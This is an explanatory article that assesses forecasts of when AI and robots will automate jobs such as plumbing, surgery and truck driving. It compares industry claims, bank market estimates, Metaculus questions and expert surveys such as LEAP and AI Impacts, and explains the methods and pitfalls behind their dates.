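# Forecasts of when AI will automate manual trades, medical procedures and management: how credible are they?

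## What does it mean to say that a job will be automated by a certain decade?

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. For most of its history, it has meant machines that repeat a narrow step in a controlled place, such as a welding arm on a car line or a program that totals a payroll. Researchers, company founders and professional forecasters now expect more because of artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns from data to handle language, images and plans. Many of them name a decade in which robots will do the work of plumbers and surgeons, and software the work of managers.

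A forecast such as "robots will replace plumbers in the 2040s" could mean that a machine will do some of a plumber's work, that a machine will be able to do all of it, that such machines will be widely used in ordinary houses, or that far fewer people will work as plumbers. These events can happen decades apart, and some could happen without the others.

### A leak behind a wall

Suppose a homeowner sees a damp patch spreading across a bathroom wall and calls a plumber. The plumber quotes a price, shuts off the water, and pressurizes the pipes while watching a gauge to work out which run leaks. The plumber then cuts a hole in the wall, takes out the split length of pipe, joins in a new piece, tests the line again and writes up the job.

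Each of those steps is a task, one activity within a job. The occupation is everything a plumber has to be able to do. O\*NET, a database of what workers in each occupation do, sponsored by the US Department of Labor, lists 30 tasks for *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters*, 24 of them core. The leak repair involves about eight. The rest include installing sewer pipe underground, reading blueprints and building codes, anchoring steel supports to ceiling joists and directing helpers.

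Task automation means that a machine does one of these activities. Plumbing already has some of it, since O\*NET lists estimating and bookkeeping software among the tools of the trade. Occupation automation means that machines can do everything the job requires without a human. Automating some tasks falls far short of automating the occupation, partly because the tasks depend on one another. A program that located leaks perfectly from sound alone might save the plumber twenty minutes, but somebody would still have to drive over, open the wall and fix the pipe.

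Researchers get different answers depending on whether they count whole jobs or the tasks within them. When the economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn allowed for the mix of tasks in each occupation, the share of jobs at high risk of automation fell to 9–14% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to the review of earlier work in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026).

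### Feasibility, deployment and employment

Automating a job is feasible if someone could build a machine that does the work better and more cheaply than people. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI researchers estimated when occupations such as surgeon and truck driver would become "fully automatable". They were told to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore any part of a job where being human is itself an advantage, as with serving on a jury. The same instructions applied to the survey's two broadest terms. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when every occupation is fully automatable. The bar was lower for single tasks, such as folding laundry. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could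 get it working in under a year, regardless of cost.

Robot plumbers could therefore be feasible while none are in use. Deployment means that machines do the work routinely for paying users, outside trials and demonstrations. Someone has to manufacture, insure and maintain the robots, and persuade homeowners to let them cut into walls. Most US states also license plumbers, often after two to five years of experience and an exam, and a licensing board would probably have to decide what to require of a robot in place of that experience.

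In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation published in Asterisk, one speaker estimated that it would take ten to twenty years to go from a fully capable prototype of a humanoid (a robot with a roughly human body) to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired copies. Another replied that companies already build humanoids by the thousands or tens of thousands, but granted that they are not very useful yet. Companies can therefore build robots in large numbers well before the robots do people's jobs.

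Employment is a separate matter. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters* reports 504,500 jobs in the trade in 2024 and projects 527,200 for 2034, a rise of about 4%. That projection could prove right even if robot plumbers were feasible by 2034 but few people had bought one. A fall in jobs would not prove automation, since a slump in building would also cause one. Cheaper leak detection might even raise the number of plumbers, if households then paid for repairs that they now put off.

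Forecasters disagree about whether total US employment will rise or fall. *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports that participants on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, expected it to fall by about 3% by 2035. At the time, the official projection was growth of about 3%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' newer *Employment Projections* (2026) put growth from 2025 to 2035 at 3.5%. The Bureau warns that the precision of its figures does not reflect their uncertainty, and that readers may learn as much from the direction and relative size of a change as from the exact numbers.

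### Exposure

Lists of jobs "at risk from AI" often rest on exposure scores, which measure something narrower than any of these events. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, count a task as exposed if access to a current AI system could at least halve the time it takes at equal quality. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose AI system can do that alone and 0 if no such speed-up is available. It scores an in-between weight, δ, if the speed-up would need extra software, links to a company's own systems, or the ability to interpret images. The score for an occupation is the average over its tasks, weighted by working time:

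exposure = sum over all tasks of (share of time on the task × score of the task)

In an invented breakdown, the leak repair takes four hours: half an hour for the quote and invoice (score 1), half an hour for booking and ordering parts through the firm's own system (score δ), and three hours of physical work (score 0). The job is about 19% exposed if δ is one half, the usual choice, 12.5% if δ is 0, and 25% if δ is 1. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle which δ is right, because it expresses how much credit to give to software that nobody has built yet. In their own index, the choice of δ determines whether they count more or fewer exposed workers than the dominant benchmark, which dates from 2023.

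None of those percentages is the probability that the plumber will lose the job. They also don't measure what robots can do, because Mouchel and colleagues had their models rate an AI system without physical sensors or moving parts. Three hours of sawing and soldering therefore score zero however good robots become. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which appeared in August 2026 and combine five such measures, do not forecast job losses or adoption, and that a "low" rating does not make an occupation safe. All five measures treat tasks as independent of one another, so they don't account for the fact that someone still has to drive over and open the wall.

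### Brooks's four time scales

Even forecasters who keep these events apart may misjudge how long each one takes. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in his essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (1 August 2026) that many bad predictions come from confusing four processes that run at very different speeds.

In the first stage, research, a new idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and some take far longer. Brooks traces today's large language models to a mathematical model of the neuron from 1943. A standard form of the artificial neuron emerged in 1960, deep networks became the leading method for labeling images in 2012, and large language models followed roughly a decade later.

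Hype moves much faster. Brooks doesn't give it a fixed duration, but he noticed that San Francisco's buses carried no advertisements for AI agents in mid-2025, and a year later nearly all their AI advertisements were for agents.

Deployment at scale, the stage from a well-engineered product to mass adoption, typically takes 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware. Brooks's software example is Linux, a free operating system that began in 1991 and that Microsoft adopted in 2012. Reshaping the economy takes longest. Brooks estimates that domestic electrification, commercial aviation and container shipping each needed more than 50 years of continuous use at scale to do so.

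Brooks complains that people jump between these scales. They hear of a research result, adopt the pace of the hype, and expect the economy to change in one, two or ten years. In the example of the leak, a robot that mends a pipe in a mock-up wall belongs to the end of the research scale. Robot plumbers on call in most towns belong to the deployment scale, and a building industry that has stopped training human plumbers belongs to the last scale.

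A reader of the essay objected that the cycles seem to be getting shorter, perhaps ten years now compared with fifty for the car. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which he attributed to the wish to live in a special age. His reply is weaker than the essay because it explains why someone might believe in acceleration without showing that the belief is false. Brooks also picked his own examples, and the Linux one is based on how long one rival company held out, which is an odd way to measure adoption in general. The reader gave no examples.

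The two are arguing about which reference class to use, meaning the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new one. The base rate is how often the predicted thing happened on time within that class. Suppose, with invented figures, that 4 of 40 old predictions about household robots came true on schedule, a base rate of 10%, while 20 of 40 predictions about software did, a base rate of 50%. A robot plumber is a machine that contains a lot of software, so a forecaster could put it in either class and arrive at either rate. Brooks's slow cases are probably a better guide to hardware that must work inside strangers' homes than to programs that draft a manager's schedule.

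### What makes a forecast checkable

A base rate requires forecasts that can be judged right or wrong, and many long-range forecasts can't be. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts that reached ten or more years ahead. He found it hard to learn much, because forecasters had often used vague wording and had rarely put a number on their confidence. One forecast he quotes, from 1983, was that "large" corporate farms under absentee owners would not account for a "significant number" of farms before 2000, with no indication of how large or how many.

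A checkable forecast has a defined event, a date, a probability and an agreed way to judge the outcome. "Robots will replace plumbers in the 2030s" has a loose date and nothing else. A checkable version, with invented numbers, could run like this:

> There is a 15% chance that, by 31 December 2039, one company in the United States will have completed 10,000 paid repairs of leaks behind finished walls in occupied homes within a single year, with no person on site or operating the machine remotely. The forecaster and a critic will together choose a panel of three people to decide whether this has happened, using company records and a sample of customers.

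Driverless taxis show why the clause about steering from elsewhere is needed. In July 2026, Brooks reviewed his 2018 forecasts in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. One was that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He had meant cars that needed no human help, but Waymo, the leading US operator, employs remote staff who can give its cars commands. Brooks chose to count such services anyway, and still expects his forecast to hold.

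Many of Brooks's entries say "no earlier than" a given year without a probability, so they come out correct even if the event never happens. Brooks now calls his dates for people on Mars wildly optimistic, but he still expects to mark them as "not wrong". Adding a probability would not let anyone judge a single forecast either, since events with a 15% chance do sometimes happen. But if a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 15% chance, about fifteen should happen, and if forty do, the probabilities were probably too low.

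Questions about automation on online forecasting platforms concern different events. On the prediction market Manifold, a question that begins *Will a robot be created that can fully substitute for and replace* a plumber, with all of the plumber's duties, before 2040 has stood at 65%. That is a forecast of feasibility, and it leaves open whether people will use such robots. Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers* concerns employment. Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) is closer to deployment, since it counts sales for domestic tasks before 2031, although a sale does not show that the robot does the housework. Its page schedules resolution for the end of 2029, a year before that period ends, so even a numerical question can have inconsistent terms.

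### Five stages, each of them likely

Brooks gave separate dates for a robot that can get around almost any American home: a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. This is worth copying, because a single date doesn't show the time between these stages.

Suppose a leak-repairing robot must pass through five stages by some deadline, and each is 80% likely if the previous one has happened. No one has measured these odds, so the 80% is only illustrative.

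| Stage | Chance, given the stage before | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | 80% | 80% |
| Reliable product | 80% | 64% |
| Approval by regulators | 80% | 51% |
| Affordable price | 80% | 41% |
| Wide use | 80% | 33% |

Multiplying an 80% chance of success for each of five stages gives about 33%, so the whole sequence is more likely to fail than to succeed even though each stage will probably succeed. At 90% per stage the result is 59%, and at 70% it is 17%, so modest disagreements about each stage lead to large disagreements about the outcome.

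The method is easy to abuse. A skeptic can push any forecast toward zero by cutting it into more and more stages and leaving each at 80%, when finer stages ought to have higher chances. Each probability must also assume that the earlier stages have succeeded. A robot that already works reliably is more likely to win approval than one whose reliability is unknown, so multiplying the chances as if the stages were unrelated gives too low an estimate. Some stages may also turn out to be unnecessary. Some places may never require approval, and builders could put pipes behind removable panels that a much simpler machine can open.

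Demonstrations are nevertheless the stage that the public sees. *Why trade jobs like plumbing are safe from A.I*, from the public broadcaster WHYY, describes a promotional video in which Atlas, a two-legged robot, throws a bag of tools through scaffolding and turns a somersault. Nikhil Krishnaswamy, a computer scientist at Colorado State University, thinks a lot still stands between such machines and fixing a pipe. A forecaster who has watched a successful demonstration may set the top row of the table to 100%, which raises the chance of wide use from 33% to 41%. Someone who becomes nearly certain of wide use after watching the video has also assigned close to 100% to the four further stages without examining them.

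The same mistake makes forecast dates too early, because each stage takes time and might also fail. A forecaster who expects a fully capable prototype in 2032 might say that robots will take over plumbing in the 2030s, but that date applies only to the prototype. If the remaining stages take the ten to twenty years that the speaker in Asterisk allowed, mass use will arrive between 2042 and 2052.

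## Which decades do forecasters name for general-purpose robots and near-human AI?

Most current forecasts for general-purpose robots, which can do many physical tasks in places built for people, fall between 2027 and the 2040s. The earliest dates tend to come from people who sell or invest in them. Forecasts for AI with near-human general ability range from 2028 to 2050, and much of that gap exists because forecasters define such AI differently.

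### Robot makers and their investors

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, has given more public dates for a humanoid robot than almost anyone. When he announced the robot, Optimus, in August 2021, he promised a prototype for the following year, and Tesla showed one walking in September 2022. His forecasts for production and use have been too early. In April 2022 he hoped to start production in 2023, and in April 2024 he told investors that Tesla might sell Optimus to outside customers by the end of 2025, but neither happened. In January 2025 he expected several thousand of the robots to be doing useful things by the end of that year. A year later he conceded that Optimus was still in research and development and was not doing significant work in Tesla's factories.

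At Davos in January 2026, Musk gave the end of 2027 as his latest date for selling Optimus to the public, about 23 months away. In April 2024 he had put the sale about 20 months away, so the date was no closer after nearly two years of work. His vaguer estimate from September 2022, that customers would be able to order the robot in three to five years, has held up better because that window closes only in September 2027. Musk has a large financial stake in Optimus. He owns Tesla shares, and the pay package shareholders approved in November 2025 includes the delivery of one million robots among its targets.

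Another maker, 1X, opened orders in October 2025 for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home, and promised the first US deliveries in 2026. It planned to have staff steer Neo remotely through chores the robot had not learned.

According to Global HR Community's *MetaTrend Robotics* (2024), the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla thinks there could be a billion two-legged robots by 2040. He gave no probability, and a claim that this "could" happen is consistent with almost any outcome.

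Industry opinion is less clear than these dates suggest. More than 2,000 executives, engineers and investors met at the Humanoids Summit in December 2025, and Fortune (2026) described a consensus among them that the only question was how long it would take. But the magazine's report from the event, Fortune (2025), described strong skepticism that truly humanlike robots would be widely adopted soon. Cosima du Pasquier, whose company Haptica Robotics works on giving robots a sense of touch, said the field had "a very, very big hill to climb", though she too has a commercial interest because her company sells help with the problem.

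### What a market size leaves out

Banks usually forecast market size. Goldman Sachs expects the humanoid robot market to reach $38 billion by 2035. Todorova (2026), writing for Barclays and the FII Institute, expects it to grow from $2–3 billion today to as much as $200 billion within about a decade. That upper limit is about five times Goldman's figure for roughly the same year. Global HR Community lists Goldman's figure alongside $3 trillion from Macquarie and $24 trillion from Ark Invest but gives no target years, so readers can't tell from the list whether the three forecasts disagree.

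Goldman's forecast of a $38 billion market in 2035, even if it is correct, doesn't establish when robots will automate particular jobs. That sum would buy 1.9 million humanoids at $20,000 each, the price Musk has predicted, or about 152,000 at $250,000, the unit cost Morgan Stanley gave in 2024. Neither count shows what work the robots would do, and the buyers could be laboratories or theme parks as well as factories.

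According to Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited*, makers built more than 20,000 humanoids in 2025, up from fewer than 2,000 in 2024, while real-world use grew by only 10%. Most of the new machines went to research, data collection and similar purposes.

Bank of America's forecast is more useful because it includes the number of robots and where they will be used. The bank expects makers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million a year by 2030. It expects 3 billion humanoids by 2060. Fortune's report on the bank's work put household humanoids in the 2040s and robots that unload trucks in 2027. The bank also cited a Counterpoint Research projection that warehouses, car plants and other factories would account for 72% of installations by 2027.

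Morgan Stanley expects about a billion humanoids in operation by 2050 and a market worth $5 trillion, according to the trade publication R&D World. Starting from Bank of America's forecast of 1.2 million a year in 2030, output would have to grow by about 30% every year for twenty years to reach that total, even if no robot wore out. Makers would then be producing some 230 million humanoids a year, compared with roughly 90 million motor vehicles today. This is possible, but it would require a huge new industry as well as a good robot.

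In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, the professional forecaster Yann Riviere points out that eliminating 7 million jobs in this one occupation would take a lot of robots. If each robot replaced one worker, making enough of them would take almost six years of the world's output at the rate Bank of America forecasts for 2030. Another professional forecaster on the same page expects real effects in the near term because humanoid robot companies are targeting this kind of work.

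The consultancy Bain is more cautious about the hardware. According to R&D World, Bain found that current humanoids run for about two hours on a battery and could take up to ten years to reach a full eight-hour shift. Fast battery swaps might get around that limit. Banks and consultancies do business with companies and investors that want to hear about large new markets, which is a reason to trust their production counts more than their 2050 totals.

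### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year study that repeatedly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The panelists have less to gain than Musk from predicting an early date, though many of the experts work in AI.

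In April and May 2026 the institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for AI about as capable as people across most cognitive work. The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its definition required a commercially available system that could do two things:

- outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job
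- run at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labor

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

People will probably quote this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", which is too strong. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches one half in the late 2050s, if it rises steadily between the dates the institute reported. (This is rough, because it combines medians from separate answers.)

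The definition also leaves out physical work, so the 2050 date does not apply to robot plumbers. The institute asked its robotics questions in a separate wave. Under the definition's cost limit, a system that managed a warehouse well at four times a manager's salary would still count as AGI, but it would fail the feasibility test, which requires the machine to be cheaper than the human worker.

The panel's forecasts of near-term software progress appear too slow. The median expert expected the best AI system at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks that take a skilled human 3.4 hours, with 80% success. While the survey was still open, the research group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers an earlier wave, in which the median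 2026 forecast for a coding benchmark was 14%, though a system had already reached 33%. These results are a reason to move the panel's software dates earlier, but a much weaker reason to move anyone's robot dates, since neither benchmark tests physical work.

Panelists also disagree a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributed about half of the variation in expert forecasts to differences between people and the rest to each person's own uncertainty. The superforecaster who blogs as Bayesian Investor forecast that the US economy would grow by 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. Still, the study found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

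### The scenario question

Many respondents probably misread the question behind the panel's most quotable early result. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and its report originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But the question had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best match for what had happened, rather than how likely the scenario was. The blogger titotal showed this in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, following up a complaint by Yarrow Bouchard on the same forum.

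These can give quite different numbers. Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress is 23% likely, that the panel would recognize it 90% of the time, and that the panel would wrongly call slower progress rapid 20% of the time. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then

(0.23 × 0.90) + (0.77 × 0.20) = 0.36

So an expert who believes in a 23% chance of rapid progress should give a 36% chance that the panel will declare it. Forecasting the share of panelists who will choose rapid progress is a separate question, and the best answer depends on the scoring rule. In titotal's example, it is about 35% if the institute penalizes the square of each error, as it did, and 20% if it penalizes the size of the error. Hardly anyone would work this out during a long survey. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted answering the wrong question.

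Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute defended the indirect wording. He argued that nobody can score an opinion about whether progress was "rapid", but the institute can check a prediction about the panel's vote. He added that a respondent who would call any outcome rapid can still usefully predict what others will say. These are good reasons to ask the indirect question, but they don't justify reporting the answer as if it were the answer to the direct one. titotal suggested asking both. The institute corrected the paper and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The corrected sentence describes the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". Karger maintained that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not undermine the other questions.

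Bouchard had another objection, which the correction doesn't address. Even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by the end of 2030, though slowly and with occasional human help. Respondents had no slower scenario to choose, so the word "slow" may have made considerable progress look like the minimum. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard compared the scenario with the median on a Metaculus question about a reliable, general household robot, which was then mid-2032. Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst whom Bouchard considers an optimist, expected the technology for household humanoids to take about another decade, or until around 2035. The institute asked for the best match, not an exact one, so respondents who expected less could still choose "slow", but the result doesn't show how many did.

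The AGI question has part of the same problem. The institute asked for the chance that more than half the panelists will agree that AGI exists, which depends on the panel's judgment as well as on the technology. This time, however, respondents gave a probability.

### Two kinds of general AI on Metaculus

In late July 2026, Metaculus forecasters' median date was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first "general" AI system. Each question lists tests that a single system must pass.

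For the weakly general question, the system must pass a conversation test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the math section of the SAT and learn to play the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. For the general question, it must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to detect it, score highly on exam questions and programming problems, and control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from instructions.

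The forecasters' expectation that robots will lag behind software explains only part of the four years between the dates, because the longer conversation and the programming test also differ. The robot test is also fairly easy compared with a trade like plumbing, since a model car comes with every part in the box, while a plumber has to find out what is behind the wall.

Another Metaculus question is about a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs under $20,000. In July 2026, 112 forecasters gave it a 74% chance of arriving before 2030. The reasons listed for a higher chance include that many robots, some of them humanoid, already cost under $20,000, and that the resolution criteria are uncertain. That uncertainty raises the chance of a "yes" without making any robot more capable. Metaculus forecasters mostly compete for points and reputation, so they have little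 reason to favor early dates, although people who expect fast progress may be more likely to take part.

### The skeptics

Brooks is one of the few skeptics who give dates. Besides those for robots that can get around a home, he expects in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that the dexterity of deployable humanoids will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He also expects walking humanoids to stay too unsafe to work close to people unless someone invents new kinds of mechanical systems. "Pathetic" is hard to score, since a hand could be much worse than a human's and still good enough to load a dishwasher. Brooks also has a commercial interest because he co-founded Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots.

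Many roboticists share his doubts about hands. At a conference in China, thousands of them watched a debate on whether humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050. The vast majority voted no beforehand, and even more did so afterward, according to Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley who also voted no, pointed out that robots can do backflips and run a half marathon faster than a person but are still far from human dexterity. The vote shows that few roboticists expect humanoids to replace most workers by 2050, though someone who voted no could still expect robot plumbers by 2045.

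SoftServe, a software company that sells robotics services, polled its own robotics engineers on when robots would become a normal part of household life. In the poll, 44% thought it would take 5 to 10 years and 41% thought it would take longer, according to 24 Техно's *Опитування SoftServe показало, коли роботи стануть частиною повсякденного життя*. The engineers put systems that fully replace skilled workers such as electricians among the three hardest goals in the field.

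Skeptical forecasts have also been wrong. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* reviews a prediction that investment in humanoids would trail off as companies struggled to find paying uses. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. The forecasters had assumed that investors would wait for useful robots, but they may still be right that the robots are slow to become useful.

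### Which forecasts can be compared?

| Who | When stated | Event | Date | Probability | What the forecaster stands to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | January 2026 | Optimus on sale to the public | End of 2027 | None | Tesla shares and pay |
| Khosla, in Global HR Community | By December 2024 | A billion two-legged robots | 2040 | None ("could") | Returns on investments |
| Goldman Sachs | 2024 | $38 billion humanoid market | 2035 | None | Business from investors |
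| Barclays, in Todorova | February 2026 | Market of up to $200 billion | About 2036 | None | Business from investors |
| Morgan Stanley, in R&D World | 2025 | A billion humanoids in operation | 2050 | None | Business from investors |
| Bank of America, in Fortune | March 2026 | Humanoids in households | 2040s | None | Business from investors |
| Panel experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI, non-physical work only | 2050 | 50%, if before 2100 | Little directly |
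| Panel superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 | 50%, if before 2100 | Reputation for accuracy |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | 50% | Points and reputation |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI, with a robot test | October 2032 | 50% | Points and reputation |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Robot under $20,000 that learns from video | Before 2030 | 74% | Points and reputation |
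| Metaculus, in a comment on titotal's post | December 2025 | Reliable, general household robot | Mid-2032 | 50% | Points and reputation |
| Brooks | For the decade to 2036 | Hands close to human dexterity | After 2036 | None | Reputation; sells wheeled robots |
| SoftServe engineers, in 24 Техно | 2026 | Robots normal in households | 5–10 years | 44% of those polled | Sales of robotics services |

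Only the panel's experts and superforecasters answered exactly the same question, and their answers differ by three years. Khosla and Morgan Stanley forecast nearly the same number of robots, but ten years apart.

Metaculus's mid-2032 and Jonas's 2035 are forecasts of when a capable household robot will exist, while Bank of America's 2040s is a forecast of when such robots will be deployed, so someone could accept all three. But if Brooks is right about hands, the Metaculus date is probably too early, because housework involves a lot of gripping and handling.

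Metaculus's 2032 for general AI and the panel's 2050 for AGI are 18 years apart, but they are dates for different events. A system could build the model car and pass the exams in 2032 without outperforming top professionals in every desk job, and one that did outperform them in 2050 might still be unable to replace a length of pipe.

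## What do surveys of AI researchers say about surgeons, drivers and all other jobs?

Few of the forecasters who predict when general-purpose robots or general AI will arrive give dates for particular jobs. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asked AI researchers for such dates in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, using almost identical questions. People still quote the 2016 forecasts that machines would be able to do a truck driver's whole job by about 2027 and a surgeon's by about 2053.

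### Who answers

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. The 2022 round had covered only two of the conferences. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the group paid participants about $50 each. About 15%, or 2,778 people, responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

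AI Impacts collected the fourth and newest set of answers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later, in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, 2,052 (about 10%) of the 19,874 people invited replied. AI Impacts kept 1,580 of these replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

These researchers all know about AI, but a forecast about surgeons or truck drivers requires more than that. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents may lack forecasting skill and knowledge of non-technical obstacles. Many are also fairly new to the field, since the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years.

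### Asking for a year or for a probability

Half of the respondents name the years by which they think there will be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that, for example, a surgeon's job is fully automatable. The other half give the probability that this will be true within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person keeps the same format throughout the survey.

The format of the question has a large effect on the answers, though it shouldn't. In 2023, the answers of people who named years implied a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, 17 years away, while those of people who gave probabilities implied the same chance by 2057, 34 years away. Listing 10, 20 and 50 years in the question may make a 50-year wait look normal, though nobody has shown that this is the cause. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight to reach their forecast of 2047.

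The way the question is asked also changes forecasts for single occupations. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw 2023 answers about retail salespeople. Of the respondents asked for the year when the chance of automation would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier. Of those asked for the probability of automation by 2043, only about half said 50% or more. This second group also disagreed widely, with the middle half of its answers ranging from 30% to 90%.

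### How thousands of answers become one date

AI Impacts first turns each person's three answers into a smooth curve, a gamma distribution. The height of the curve, F(t), is the chance that the event has happened within t years of the survey:

F(t) = 1/(Γ(k) θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

The numbers k and θ set the shape of the curve and how far it stretches into the future, and the constant Γ(k) makes the curve level off at 100%. A computer picks the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps in probability between the curve and the three answers. AI Impacts then averages the heights of everyone's curves, year by year. The published date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

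Suppose three hypothetical researchers put the chance of HLMI arriving by 2047 at 95%, 45% and 10%. The average is 50%, so the published date is 2047, even though none of the three put the chance at 50%.

Averaging the years themselves would be misleading. In 2023, among the people who named a year for a 50% chance of FAOL, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years. A few of them must have entered enormous numbers, perhaps to mean "never".

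The fitted curves also introduce errors, because a curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. But when he switched to curves that pass exactly through every answer, the combined results barely changed. He sells access to the software that draws those curves, so this finding goes against his financial interest.

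A more serious problem is that the average hides a split among respondents. Adamczewski found that one large group gives FAOL a chance close to zero by 2080 and by 2100, while another gives it a chance close to 100%. In his rerun, the average chance reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in about 2110 (the published figure is 2116) and 80% only in 2843. The published date comes from averaging these two groups, and few researchers may believe it.

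### The dates, round by round

| Year of survey | HLMI (every task), 50% chance | FAOL (every occupation), 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 | about 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In the 2016 round, AI researchers' forecasts for automating individual jobs were about 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople and 2053 for surgeons. AI Impacts later repeated these questions and also asked about AI researchers, but the headline results are for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). Portfolio gives no date for any single job from the newest round. The 2053 date for surgeons therefore reflects what AI researchers thought in 2016, before large language models.

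The surgeon date no longer fits the researchers' broader forecasts. They now give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, which includes every part of a surgical operation. The 2027 date for truck drivers is only months away and people still drive nearly all trucks, but the question was about feasibility, not use.

The survey also has one question close to the building trades, about when a machine could physically install the electrical wiring in a new home. In 2023, researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2040. Wiring was one of only six tasks out of 39 that they expected to take more than ten years. About 250 people answered, and the survey set a lower standard for automating single tasks than whole jobs. Wiring a new house is also easier than repairing the wiring in an old one, because the walls are still open.

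The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved just one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The obvious cause is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those two surveys. Grace and colleagues report that widening the pool of respondents from two publication venues to six had no notable effect on opinion.

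But the same respondents' forecasts for particular tasks hardly changed. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, the forecast date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average shift was one year. Seeing a chatbot for the first time might reasonably lead a researcher to bring every date forward, but it is harder to see why the forecast for doing everything should jump by decades when those for particular tasks moved so little.

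The 48-year shift in the 50% date is partly explained by the shape of the averaged curve. On Adamczewski's figures, the average chance of FAOL rises by about half a percentage point a year between 2051 and 2110, and much more slowly after that. If every respondent became slightly more optimistic and the whole curve rose by five points, the 50% date would come about ten years earlier on the steep part and far more than that on the flat part. A fairly small change of opinion can therefore move the date by 48 years, which is a good reason not to read much into it.

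### Why would all jobs take decades longer than all tasks?

Occupations are made of tasks, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Instead, researchers in 2023 put it 69 years later.

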